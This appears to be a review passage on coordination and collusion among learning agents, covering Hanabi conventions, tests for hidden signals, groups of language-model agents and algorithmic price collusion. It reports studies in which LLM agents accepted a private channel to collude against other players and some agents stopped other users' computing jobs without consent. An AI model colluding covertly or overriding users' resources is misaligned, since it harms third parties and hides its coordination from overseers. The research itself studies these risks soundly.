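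The researchers tested this on SAD, the leading reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi at the time, with 12 agents for each version. Out of a possible 25 points, SAD agents averaged 23.97 in self-play, with the partners they had trained with, and 2.52 in cross-play, with agents trained separately. In one cross-play pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", which its partner took as "play your second card". Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. An extra training task, in which agents predicted whether their cards were playable, raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Self-play scores were about 24 for every version, so they could not be used to tell how private the codes were.

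Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game of Hanabi with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Three failed plays end the game, and this happened in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent of games with the self-play agent. Yet the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A good cross-play score among near-identical systems therefore doesn't mean that people can follow them.

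Other-Play removes only codes that depend on telling equivalent things apart. One of its agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that works however the colours are permuted. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that the method can leave several equally good solutions that don't work together. A rule for breaking ties would fix this, but they point out that the approach was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

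### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning instead changes how agents interpret past moves. Each agent learns as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen everyone's past actions, while expecting future actions to come from the policy it is now learning. If π₀ is random, an agent told that a card is green learns that the card is green but infers nothing from its partner's choice to give that hint.

In the pet game, this makes the light useless. Bob would respond to it by stopping for 0.5, so Alice does better to remove the barrier, and the pair earns 10 − 5 = 5. All ten runs learned this and scored 5 in both self-play and cross-play. That is half of what a private code could earn, but agents that had not trained together could also achieve it.

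Conventions can then return in a controlled way. Level 2 uses the level 1 policy as its π₀, so its agents can infer that a partner probably had a sensible reason for a move. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agents' choices, each level has only one solution. These are their average scores in two-player Hanabi:

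| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With an agent imitating human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents had different network designs, so their row is not strictly comparable. Level 1 shows that much of a good Hanabi score needs no conventions. Its agents already knew the colour and number of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played.

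Off-belief learning guarantees a single solution only when agents take turns. At the junction, both cars move at once, so there are no past moves to reinterpret. Off-belief learning then becomes ordinary self-play, and separate runs can settle on opposite rules. Designers can make the agents choose in a fixed order without seeing each other's choices, but the order may change what the agents learn.

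### Compatibility in newer work

More recent work suggests that ordinary training can also produce compatible agents. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) studies a common training bonus that rewards agents for keeping their actions random. It proves that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats equivalent actions alike. In the paper's example, two agents earn 2 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, lose 2 if one chooses each, and earn 1 if either chooses action 3. Teams trained by self-play settle on action 1 or action 2, so agents paired across a large population of these teams average 0. With a large bonus, separate runs all favour action 3.

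In Hanabi, standard PPO agents with a bonus weight of 0.05 did better in cross-play between seeds than all earlier specialised methods. After training, each agent took its most probable action, which often recovers the points lost to randomness. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree produced very poor play.

Most cross-play tests vary only the random seed, but agents from separate developers would also run different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026) trained Other-Play agents in Yokai using 22 versions of the software, and kept the 11 versions whose agents played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so programming details mattered little for this method and game. But all these agents used the same training method, which people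 and most unfamiliar agents would not have used.

### Finding the conventions in a record of play

Cross-play shows that a convention exists but not what it is. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measure conventions in Hanabi directly. For every card played, they calculate the exact probability of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

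In one example, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. Eight unseen cards fit that description, and three of them are playable, so playing the card should fail five times out of eight. If such plays fail much less often, the partner's choice of hints must have conveyed something more. The partner need not be using a private code, because a tendency to hint playable cards would also lower the failure rate.

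The gap was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of experienced human players. For off-belief learning it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, as expected if higher levels use more conventions. Fukushima and colleagues also examined games between people and three hand-written agents. With all three partners, people played cards that had a literal failure probability of about 40 per cent. Those plays failed 14.4 per cent of the time with one partner and 34.4 per cent with another, so people evidently learned much more from some partners' hints than from others'.

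*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) identifies many of the conventions. Playing a card as soon as a partner hints its colour accounts for three quarters of the level 5 agents' gap. If the hints are taken literally, such plays should fail 41.1 per cent of the time, but only 0.8 per cent did. Human players also use a convention that the agents hardly ever use, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. In the clearest form of this convention, plays that should have failed 69.6 per cent of the time failed only 5.7 per cent of the time. This would baffle a newcomer, but the players' online community publishes and teaches its conventions, so anyone can look them up.

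### Testing whether a signal matters

A signal can have high mutual information with agents' actions even if the agents ignore it, because both may have a common cause. An observer who relies on this measure to tell whether agents use a signal can therefore be badly misled. Suppose a car's class and its action both always match the longer of two queues. If each queue is longer half the time, class and action share one bit of mutual information, the maximum possible here. But the car's policy may read the queues directly from the camera and ignore the class.

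Taking account of what the car has seen doesn't solve the problem. As noted earlier, the car's history h fixes COLA's class c, so:

I(c; a | h) = 0

This holds whether the policy depends entirely on the class or not at all. SIC, described earlier, avoids the difficulty because its signal is random and independent of the state.

Mutual information can also miss a real influence. Suppose a car goes when a signal bit differs from its one-bit camera reading, and stops when they match. If both bits are fair and independent, the signal and the action have zero mutual information, yet changing the signal always changes the action.

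Fukushima and colleagues cite a related distinction that Lowe and colleagues made in 2019 between positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening, where the messages influence what the receiver does. A link between a sender's message and its own next action is evidence only of signalling, since the receiver may be ignoring the message.

A stronger test changes the signal and holds everything else fixed. An experimenter replaces the class c with a class c′ from another moment and measures how far the action probabilities move:

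D = average of ½ Σ | π(a | h, c) − π(a | h, c′) |

where the sum runs over actions and the average over histories and replacement classes. D is 0 if the policy ignores the class. In COLA, this would show whether the classes cause the different tactics that Xu and colleagues saw under them, or merely accompany them.

The experimenter can also measure how the team's reward changes after giving every agent the same wrong class, which removes the information about the situation but keeps the agents in agreement. Giving each agent a different wrong class removes the agreement too, and the extra loss of reward indicates how much the agents depend on matching one another.

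Replacement may produce combinations of history and class that never occurred in training, so agents may behave oddly just because the input is unfamiliar. A control helps to separate this general disruption from the loss of a meaningful signal. Fukushima and Puphal used one when they blocked level 5 Hanabi agents from making certain plays. Blocking the type of play that contributed most to the convention gap lowered the score by 0.39 points per game, while blocking equally frequent plays at random lowered it by 0.27, a difference small enough to be chance.

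That effect may be so small because agents can often replace one convention with another. Blocking the eight largest contributors together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking them one at a time add up to only 0.77. In another test, agents that could not play a card immediately after a colour hint often played it a turn later. Testing signals one at a time can therefore badly understate how much a team relies on them. The blocked agents might have recovered some of the loss, though, if they had been able to retrain.

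### Groups of language-model agents

In some groups, coordination lies in how the members' actions fit together, and there is no single inferred signal to replace. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied this with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know one another's guesses or how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

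This feedback is a shared signal, but the agents must not all respond to it the same way. If the target is 163, ten guesses of 16 add up to 160 and ten guesses of 17 add up to 170, so identical agents can alternate between these totals forever. The group succeeds if, for instance, seven agents guess 16 and three guess 17.

Riedl compared three prompts, testing each on 200 groups. The plain prompt explained the game and advised the agents to keep halving the range of possible numbers. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, an occupation and a personality. The third prompt kept the personas and asked the agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

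The analysis separates two kinds of information that agents can carry about what happens next. Redundant information is available from either of two agents alone, as when both always move in the same direction. Synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, if a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, neither switch alone reveals anything about the light, but the pair determines it. For two agents X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, the total information is:

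I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

where the unique terms are what only one of the agents reveals.

In the main test, Y was the pair's guesses in the next round, and about 32 per cent of the groups showed significant synergy. A second test was whether the group's total error predicted its own future value better than the separate agents did. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance, although the pooled result was highly significant. The evidence for synergy is therefore stronger for pairs than for whole groups. Agents with personas differed more consistently in how they guessed, and those with the third prompt differed most. Sets of three agents reliably predicted the group's later error only under the third prompt, and even there the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair's prediction.

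Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better (interaction coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs a common aim as well as complementary roles, which fits a task where agents must all respond to the feedback but not all by the same amount. However, the link between synergy and success is not firmly established. Riedl measured synergy over the first ten rounds, by which time 23 per cent of the groups had finished, and had to adjust statistically for their absence. The evidence that the third prompt raised success by increasing synergy also narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

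Results with four other models suggest that personas helped more reliably than thinking about the other agents. These are the percentages of groups that succeeded:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Qwen3 agents often got stuck in loops of reasoning about one another, so Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess if they kept reconsidering.

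The agents explained their guesses in plain English. One chose 6 because others might pick 4, 5, 7 or 8. A person could follow every explanation and still miss that the group had divided into roles, because seeing that pattern requires comparing the agents' guesses over many rounds.

### What a synergy score can establish

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, defend these measures but set out their limits. A synergy score depends on what the researcher counts as the parts, the outcome and the time step, and on the rule for calculating redundancy. For example, suppose two people each toss a fair coin and win only if both coins show heads. Together, the coins carry 0.81 bits of information about the result. Under one common rule, 0.5 bits of this is synergy, while another method that Riedl and Rosas describe gives 0.31.

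Synergy in observed behaviour also doesn't show what caused it. Agents that respond to the same feedback can look coordinated, and small samples tend to inflate synergy estimates, so researchers compare the score with scores from shuffled data. Riedl and Rosas argue that a causal claim requires changing something at random, such as the prompt, and seeing whether synergy changes. Riedl's experiment randomized prompts to test their effect on coordination, but it did not randomize synergy itself, so the relationship between synergy and success remains a correlation. Even a well-supported score shows only that the agents carry joint information about the outcome, not whether their coordination harms anyone.

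### Opacity and harm

A convention that outsiders cannot read does not necessarily harm them. A Hanabi pair that uses "red" to mean "play your newest card" may be impossible for a spectator to follow, but both players share the score and nobody loses. The people who did badly with the self-play agent suffered from miscoordination rather than collusion, because the agent's score fell along with theirs. If two pairs were competing for money, the same code could give one pair an advantage at the other's expense.

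A harmful arrangement can also be readable to outsiders. Two sellers might announce that each will match the other's price increases, and customers would understand the policy but still pay more because of it. An auditor checking for collusion therefore has to compare gains and losses with a baseline, such as the competitive price, even after decoding the signal.

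## When a shared signal helps some agents at others' expense

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formal definition of collusion that covers learning agents in general. It applies to partially observable stochastic games, where each agent has its own observations and reward. The definition compares the agents' rewards, regardless of their intentions.

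Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) restate it in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. Let Uₖ(π) be agent k's expected discounted reward when all agents follow the joint policy π. A joint policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to a baseline π if there is a group C of at least two colluders, and a separate group V of at least one victim, such that:

Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every colluder j in C

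Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every victim i in V

Strong collusion also requires both π and π′ to be Nash equilibria, so that no agent could gain by changing only its own policy.

Zeng and Rudzicz apply the weak version to Liar's Bar, a bluffing game for four language-model agents. A player lays one to three cards face down and claims they all match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of a simulated revolver with one bullet in six chambers. The researchers offered agents a private channel for messaging one partner and described it as unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models they tested accepted at least 98 per cent of these offers. The other two refused every time, but accepted 58 and 100 per cent of offers when the researchers described the channel neutrally, without mentioning unfairness.

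In games between agents running on small open-weight models, the channel cut the partners' challenge rate from 0.976 to 0.307, and 73.7 per cent of their messages contained promises not to challenge each other. Their average reward rose from 10.33 to 31.80 per game, while the other two players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06, which meets the weak definition. The partners gained about 25 times as much as the others lost, which was possible because the game isn't zero-sum. The channel would therefore look like an improvement if judged only by the total score.

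### Victims outside the game

Under this definition, only agents in the game can be victims, so it can miss harm to customers in market simulations. Simulations of competing sellers often represent customers only as a formula that turns prices into sales. If two sellers keep prices high, both gain and no agent in the model loses. A modeller could fix this by adding the customers as players with no choices to make.

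Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, instead measure the welfare of a third party, W, separately. They use "collusion" for outcomes in which the agents earn more than at the Nash equilibrium while the third party does worse than it would there:

W(collusive play) < W(Nash play)

Their formal definition also requires agents to sustain the arrangement by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it. Under this definition, sellers who reached high prices without such threats would not be colluding, although their customers would pay just as much.

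### Heads or tails against an opponent

The team game from earlier shows how much the baseline matters. Two teammates each choose heads or tails, and they win 1 from an opponent if they match and the opponent has named the other side. Otherwise nobody pays. The teammates can guarantee an average win of ¼ with private coins and ½ with a secret shared coin.

Switching from private coins to the secret coin is strong collusion. Both teammates gain and the opponent loses. If the opponent names each side half the time, no player could do better by changing policy alone, before or after the switch.

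In a different baseline, both teammates always choose heads and the opponent always names heads, so the team earns 0. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because a teammate who switches to tails alone only breaks the match. If all three players start tossing private coins, the team's average rises to ¼ at the opponent's expense. By the definition, this too is strong collusion, even though the teammates now act independently. Meeting the definition shows who gained and who lost, but not whether coordination was the cause.

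An inferred signal gives the team an average payoff between ¼ and ½. Suppose each teammate's signal points to heads half the time, and the two signals agree with probability a. The teammates then both choose heads with probability a/2 and both choose tails with the same probability, so the team wins a/2 on average whichever side the opponent names. The two cameras that agree 82 per cent of the time give the team 0.41. If the signals agree only half the time, the team does no better than with private coins.

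The signal must also be balanced. Suppose the teammates both choose heads 75 per cent of the time, both choose tails 15 per cent of the time, and differ the other 10 per cent of the time. They agree more often than the cameras do, but an opponent who always names heads limits them to 0.15. Putting most situations in one class can make it easier for agents to agree, but it also makes them easy for an adaptive opponent to exploit.

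Secrecy matters just as much. If the opponent can read the signal, it names the side the teammates are about to choose, and they never win. Even a partial view helps it a great deal. Suppose each teammate follows a camera that misreads a hidden bit a tenth of the time, and the opponent has a third camera that misreads the same bit with probability e. All errors are independent, and the opponent names the side its own camera shows. The team wins when both teammates read the bit correctly and the opponent doesn't, or the other way round:

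0.81e + 0.01(1 − e) = 0.01 + 0.8e

The table compares this with the team's average when it uses coins. The columns show how often the opponent misreads the hidden bit or the shared coin.

| What the teammates follow | 50% (no information) | 30% | 10% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private coins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Noisy readings of a hidden bit | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| A shared coin | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

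If the opponent misreads the bit less than 30 per cent of the time, the teammates would do better to ignore their cameras and toss private coins. They could agree to choose the opposite of what they see, but this would work only until the opponent learned the rule. A secret random seed would protect them for longer, and a team that has one doesn't need the cameras in this game.

A coalition needs secrecy only if its victim can respond. The opponent here can respond by changing the side it names, but a customer who knows that two sellers are keeping prices high may have nowhere else to buy.

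### Teams that plan before play

Card games have the same structure on a larger scale. In bridge, the rules make the two defenders partners against the declarer. In three-player poker, two players who secretly agree to share their winnings are cheating the third. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a definition based only on rewards cannot distinguish the partnership from the fraud. We also need to know whether the players are meant to compete under the rules.

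Farina, Celli and colleagues studied both kinds of team in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (2018). Their teams can agree on tactics before the game, but during play they communicate only through moves that everyone can see. Just before the game, a coordination device draws one joint plan at random from a list, and each member carries out its own part. The opponent may know the probabilities but not the draw. The team and the opponent are in a team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device when the team's probabilities and the opponent's strategy are best replies to each other. Their follow-up, *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation*, notes that the best such a team can do is draw its strategies from a joint distribution at the start.

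This device resembles the traffic light in a correlated equilibrium, but the members don't each need a personal incentive to follow it. Farina and colleagues explain that the members can share their winnings, so they all want the team to succeed. Poker players who each kept their own winnings would need another reason to follow a plan that cost them chips.

Finding the best plan is hard because the number of joint plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. Farina and colleagues' algorithm, fictitious team-play, alternates between finding the team's best plan against the opponent's average past play and finding the opponent's best reply to the team's average past play. These averages converge to the equilibrium.

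The researchers ran the algorithm on seven small versions of three-player poker, with each player in turn as the opponent. The team at least broke even in 16 of the 21 cases and lost in the other five, always with the third player as the opponent. The paper's statement that the team's value was non-negative in "almost all" games is therefore generous. Breaking even is also a poor baseline, since some seats may be better than others. It is more useful to compare the team with the same two players acting independently, and Farina and colleagues report that the players did substantially better when they coordinated.

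### Learning to use a secret signal

Fictitious team-play needs a full description of the game. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Celli, Bongo and colleagues, 2019) instead has agents learn to use a coordination device by trial and error. Its method, Soft Team Actor-Critic, draws one of a few equally likely signals before each game and shows it to both teammates. The signals mean nothing at first. Additional networks, shared by both teammates, turn the signal into weights for each teammate's policy network. Celli and colleagues found this sharing essential for the signals to acquire a common meaning.

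A test of Soft Team Actor-Critic used a version of heads or tails with a prize of 100 and measured what the team earned against an opponent who played the best reply. The team can guarantee 25 without coordination and 50 with it. One method without signals came close to 25. Another kept switching between two fixed plans, in which both teammates played left or both played right, and the opponent exploited this as soon as it noticed. With two signals, Soft Team Actor-Critic came close to 50.

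In a harder version, the team won 100 on one side and 50 on the other. The best strategy is to choose the side worth 50 two thirds of the time, which guarantees about 33 on average. Two equally likely signals, one for each side, guarantee only 25. Given three signals, the agents learned to use two for the side worth 50 and one for the other. The signal also helped in a small poker game, although teammates there could already coordinate fairly well by watching each other's moves.

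A later method, introduced in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021), also learns how often to draw each signal, so it doesn't need spare signals to produce uneven odds. Teammates first practise while sharing all their private information. The method then trains the signal probabilities and the separate policies on the recorded games. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that it finds the best coordinated strategy when the teammates observe the same things. If their observations differ, the recorded games may depend on facts that one teammate won't be able to see later. In experiments, the method reached coordinated equilibria in games where earlier learning methods had failed.

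In all these studies, the researchers decided who was on the team and gave its members a common reward. The results show that agents can readily learn to use a secret signal against an opponent, but are weak evidence that agents with separate rewards would form such a coalition on their own.

### A fishery with a common calendar

A shared signal can also stop self-interested agents from harming one another. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulated groups of up to 64 agents fishing a single stock. Each agent keeps the income from its own catch, but a smaller stock hurts them all. The agents learn separately and see only their own past efforts and rewards, not how many fish are left or what the others are doing.

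At each step, every agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing. Let s be the current stock, E the agents' total effort, and S the level at which an unfished stock settles. For stocks up to 2S, the total catch is:

H = s × E/(2S), or the whole stock if E exceeds 2S

Each agent's share of the catch is proportional to its effort. The x = s − H fish that remain then reproduce at growth rate r:

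next stock = x · exp[ r(1 − x/S) ]

Total effort therefore determines what fraction of the stock the agents catch. With r = 1 and S = 100, catching 43 per cent at each step gives a steady catch of about 33 per step. If the agents take 60 per cent, the stock shrinks until they catch only about 13 per step, and if they keep taking more than about 63 per cent, the fish die out. Yet an agent that considers only the current step always fishes as hard as it can.

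Danassis and colleagues then showed all the agents a repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers, like the days of the week. The numbers carried no information about the fish, and the researchers did not change the rewards or the learning method. With this signal, the agents developed conventions based on time. They could take turns, vary their effort with the number, or leave periods for the stock to recover.

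The signal raised social welfare, the sum of all the agents' rewards, by 258 per cent on average. It also widened, by an average of 46 per cent, the range of conditions under which the agents fished sustainably, and sped up learning by 13 per cent where fish were scarce. The largest welfare gain was 3,306 per cent, so a few cases in which agents earned almost nothing without the signal may account for much of the average. The signal is completely predictable, which would make it useless in heads or tails, but the fishers have no opponent to hide it from.

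### When restraint harms buyers

A cartel also restrains output, in order to raise prices. The fishery model cannot show this kind of harm because the price doesn't depend on the catch and there are no buyers. Suppose instead that the price were 40 minus the total catch, again with r = 1 and S = 100:

| Steady catch | Price | Fishers' total income |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (overfished) | 27 | 351 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 |
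| 33 (largest sustainable catch) | 7 | 231 |

Fishers who coordinated to maximise their income would catch 20 fish. Buyers would get more fish at a lower price than under overfishing. But they would get fewer fish than at the largest sustainable catch, and pay almost three times as much for each one. Fishers could use the same calendar to coordinate on either catch.

Sivachandran and Paleja's definition of collusion takes Nash play as the baseline. If fishers who didn't coordinate would overfish, a catch of 20 would not count as collusion, even though a monopolist would choose the same catch. A regulator who knew that the stock could support a catch of 33 might reasonably call it collusion.

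### When everyone responds alike

The fishers could take turns because each learned its own response to the same number. Agents that run on the same language model and receive identical prompts have no such differences. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to finish on either of two servers before a deadline. One server had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable.

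In one test, nine agents each had one job left for the last round, when the recovered server could complete six jobs and the other server could complete two. Before that round, the researchers showed all nine agents a record of a successful request to the recovered server. In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that knew the recovery was permanent, every agent chose that server. Each group therefore completed six jobs, but would have completed eight if two agents had used the other server. An agent that switched alone would have been certain to finish its job, instead of having a six-in-nine chance, so selfishness doesn't explain their choice.

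Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents numbers without saying what they were for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups completed more jobs when each member received a different number than when all received the same one. The agents chose each server about as often overall as before, but they spread out more within each round. A common signal helps agents do different things only if something also distinguishes them, as a traffic light does by showing each road its own colour.

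### One agent for everyone, or one each

Another way to get a common plan is to let one agent act for everybody. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves all users, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can send messages. The users had different goals but depended on the same limited resource. They were researchers sharing a computing budget, developers trying to merge code before a release, or patients seeking urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. These are the average results for two models, in per cent:

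| Environment and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, relative to the optimum | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code release: value of merged changes, relative to the best plan | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

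In a fourth environment, where groups ordered food or booked trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

The coordinator sees every request at once, which could explain part of its advantage but doesn't seem to explain all of it. In the clinic, the researchers sometimes spread the facts about a patient over several calls. When they did, in 57 per cent of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, the agent handling the patient had all the facts by its last action and still didn't make the booking. In the computing environment, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

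Messages did not reliably give the agents a shared signal. In the food and travel tasks, the user's request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 per cent of completed team episodes, but it was in that agent's context at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent, because agents often ordered before reading their messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read everything. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these episodes succeeded under the rule, compared with 46 per cent when rerun without it.

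A simple shared signal worked well in the code-release environment. The researchers gave all the agents the release manager's order of priorities and added a lead agent whose first message dropped the last item on the list. Teams running on either model reached 97 per cent of the best plan's value, more than the coordinator had achieved. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the list alone.

Better group results can still come at one user's expense. In the computing environment, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the other users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, even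 though some users lost their work. An agent that does this alone is not colluding, since collusion takes at least two agents, but a score for the whole group would not show the loss, just as the total score did not in Liar's Bar.

A single agent coordinating for competing sellers could set all their prices, as a cartel would. Sivachandran and Paleja cite a lawsuit about software with a similar role. In August 2024, the US government sued RealPage, alleging that landlords who set rents with its software had been able to raise them together on millions of apartments without expressly agreeing to do so.

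## High prices sustained by punishment

Sellers can keep prices high without common software or an agreement. In tacit collusion, each avoids undercutting the other because it expects a price cut to start a price war. Without that threat, high prices may just mean that the sellers haven't noticed that a cut would be profitable.

### The two-seller market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover such threats by trial and error. Two sellers each offer one product, which costs them 1 per unit. In every period they set their prices at the same time, and seller i's sales are:

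qᵢ = exp[4(2 − pᵢ)] / ( exp[4(2 − p₁)] + exp[4(2 − p₂)] + 1 )

Sales are a share of all potential buyers, and the 1 in the denominator stands for those who buy neither product. A seller that cuts its price wins some of its rival's buyers but never all of them, because the products differ.

If the sellers care only about the current period, both charge about 1.47, the competitive (Nash) price, and each earns 0.223. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each.

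Each seller learns by the Q-learning rule given earlier, with its profit as the reward. The state is the pair of prices from the last period, and the action is the seller's next price. With 15 possible prices, the table of estimates has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The sellers exchange no messages and start with no information about demand.

In period t, each seller picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. The main experiment used a learning rate α of 0.15, a discount factor γ of 0.95 and β = 0.000004, so sellers still chose at random about 14 per cent of the time after 500,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and ended each one when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

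They measured the outcome with a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. In this market, a seller who earns 0.280 per period has an index of 0.5.

### Why restraint can pay

Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.92. If one cuts its price to 1.66, the best reply to a rival charging 1.92, its profit for that period rises from 0.337 to 0.412, while its rival's falls to about 0.20. The cut would be profitable if the rival never reacted.

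Now suppose the rival answers any cut by charging the competitive price forever, a plan known as a grim trigger. The threat is credible because, once both sellers charge that price, neither can gain by changing its own. At γ = 0.95, restraint is worth 0.337/(1 − 0.95), or 6.74. A cut is worth 0.412 now and 0.223 in every later period, which comes to 0.412 + 0.95 × 0.223/0.05, or 4.65. At γ = 0.35, restraint is worth only 0.52 and a cut 0.53, so the threat no longer works. The two are equal when

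γ = (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4

Much less punishment is enough to deter a patient seller. At γ = 0.95, a single period at the competitive price costs the seller 0.95 × (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.11, which is more than the 0.075 it gains from the cut. Sellers can therefore return to high prices soon after a cut and still have reason not to cheat.

### What the sellers learned

In the main experiment, the profit index averaged 0.85. It stayed between about 0.7 and 0.9 when Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration across 10,000 combinations. Prices settled at constant levels in 64 per cent of sessions and moved in short cycles in most of the rest.

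To test whether the threat of punishment kept these prices high, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period after learning had ended, then let both sellers follow their learned rules again. In one common case, both had been charging 1.78, and the rival responded to a cut of any size by charging about 1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The seller that cut its price lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average. Cutting to the most profitable price for that period did not raise its discounted profit in more than 95 per cent of cases.

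Small price cuts give the clearest sign of punishment. When the researchers lowered one seller's price only from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers charged about 1.55 in the next period. If prices were only drifting back to their earlier level, they would not have fallen much further first. The sellers never learned a grim trigger strategy, probably because their experimenting during training would soon have set off an endless price war by accident.

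The sellers also priced almost competitively when threats could not work. With γ = 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could arise because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available. The index was also low when the sellers could not remember past prices, though other learners have reached high prices where punishment is impossible. However, the index rose slightly as γ fell below 0.35, which threats cannot explain. Calvano and colleagues suggest that changing γ also changes how fast the sellers effectively learn.

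Collusion weakened as the market became more complicated but didn't disappear. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It fell below 0.6 when another seller entered and left at random, and punishments were then mild enough that many price cuts were profitable.

The learned arrangements were also specific to each pair. When the researchers matched sellers from different sessions, a form of cross-play, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2. The new pairs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

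Learning from scratch would be slow in a real market. At one typical setting it took 850,000 periods, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Profits start to rise much earlier, and firms could train their programs in a simulator first. But the rematching test suggests that a program trained in a simulator would still have to learn how to collude with its actual rival.

### When sellers cannot see each other's actions

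In this market, last period's prices are a public signal. Both sellers see the same two prices, so they can switch from high prices to a price war, and back, at the same time. If rivals' actions are hidden, a seller has to infer cheating from indirect evidence such as a fall in the market price, which weak demand can also cause.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, show how a cartel can survive this uncertainty. The firms choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on their total output and on a random demand shock that none of them observes. They restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then produce competitive amounts for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A firm that secretly produces more earns more now but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger.

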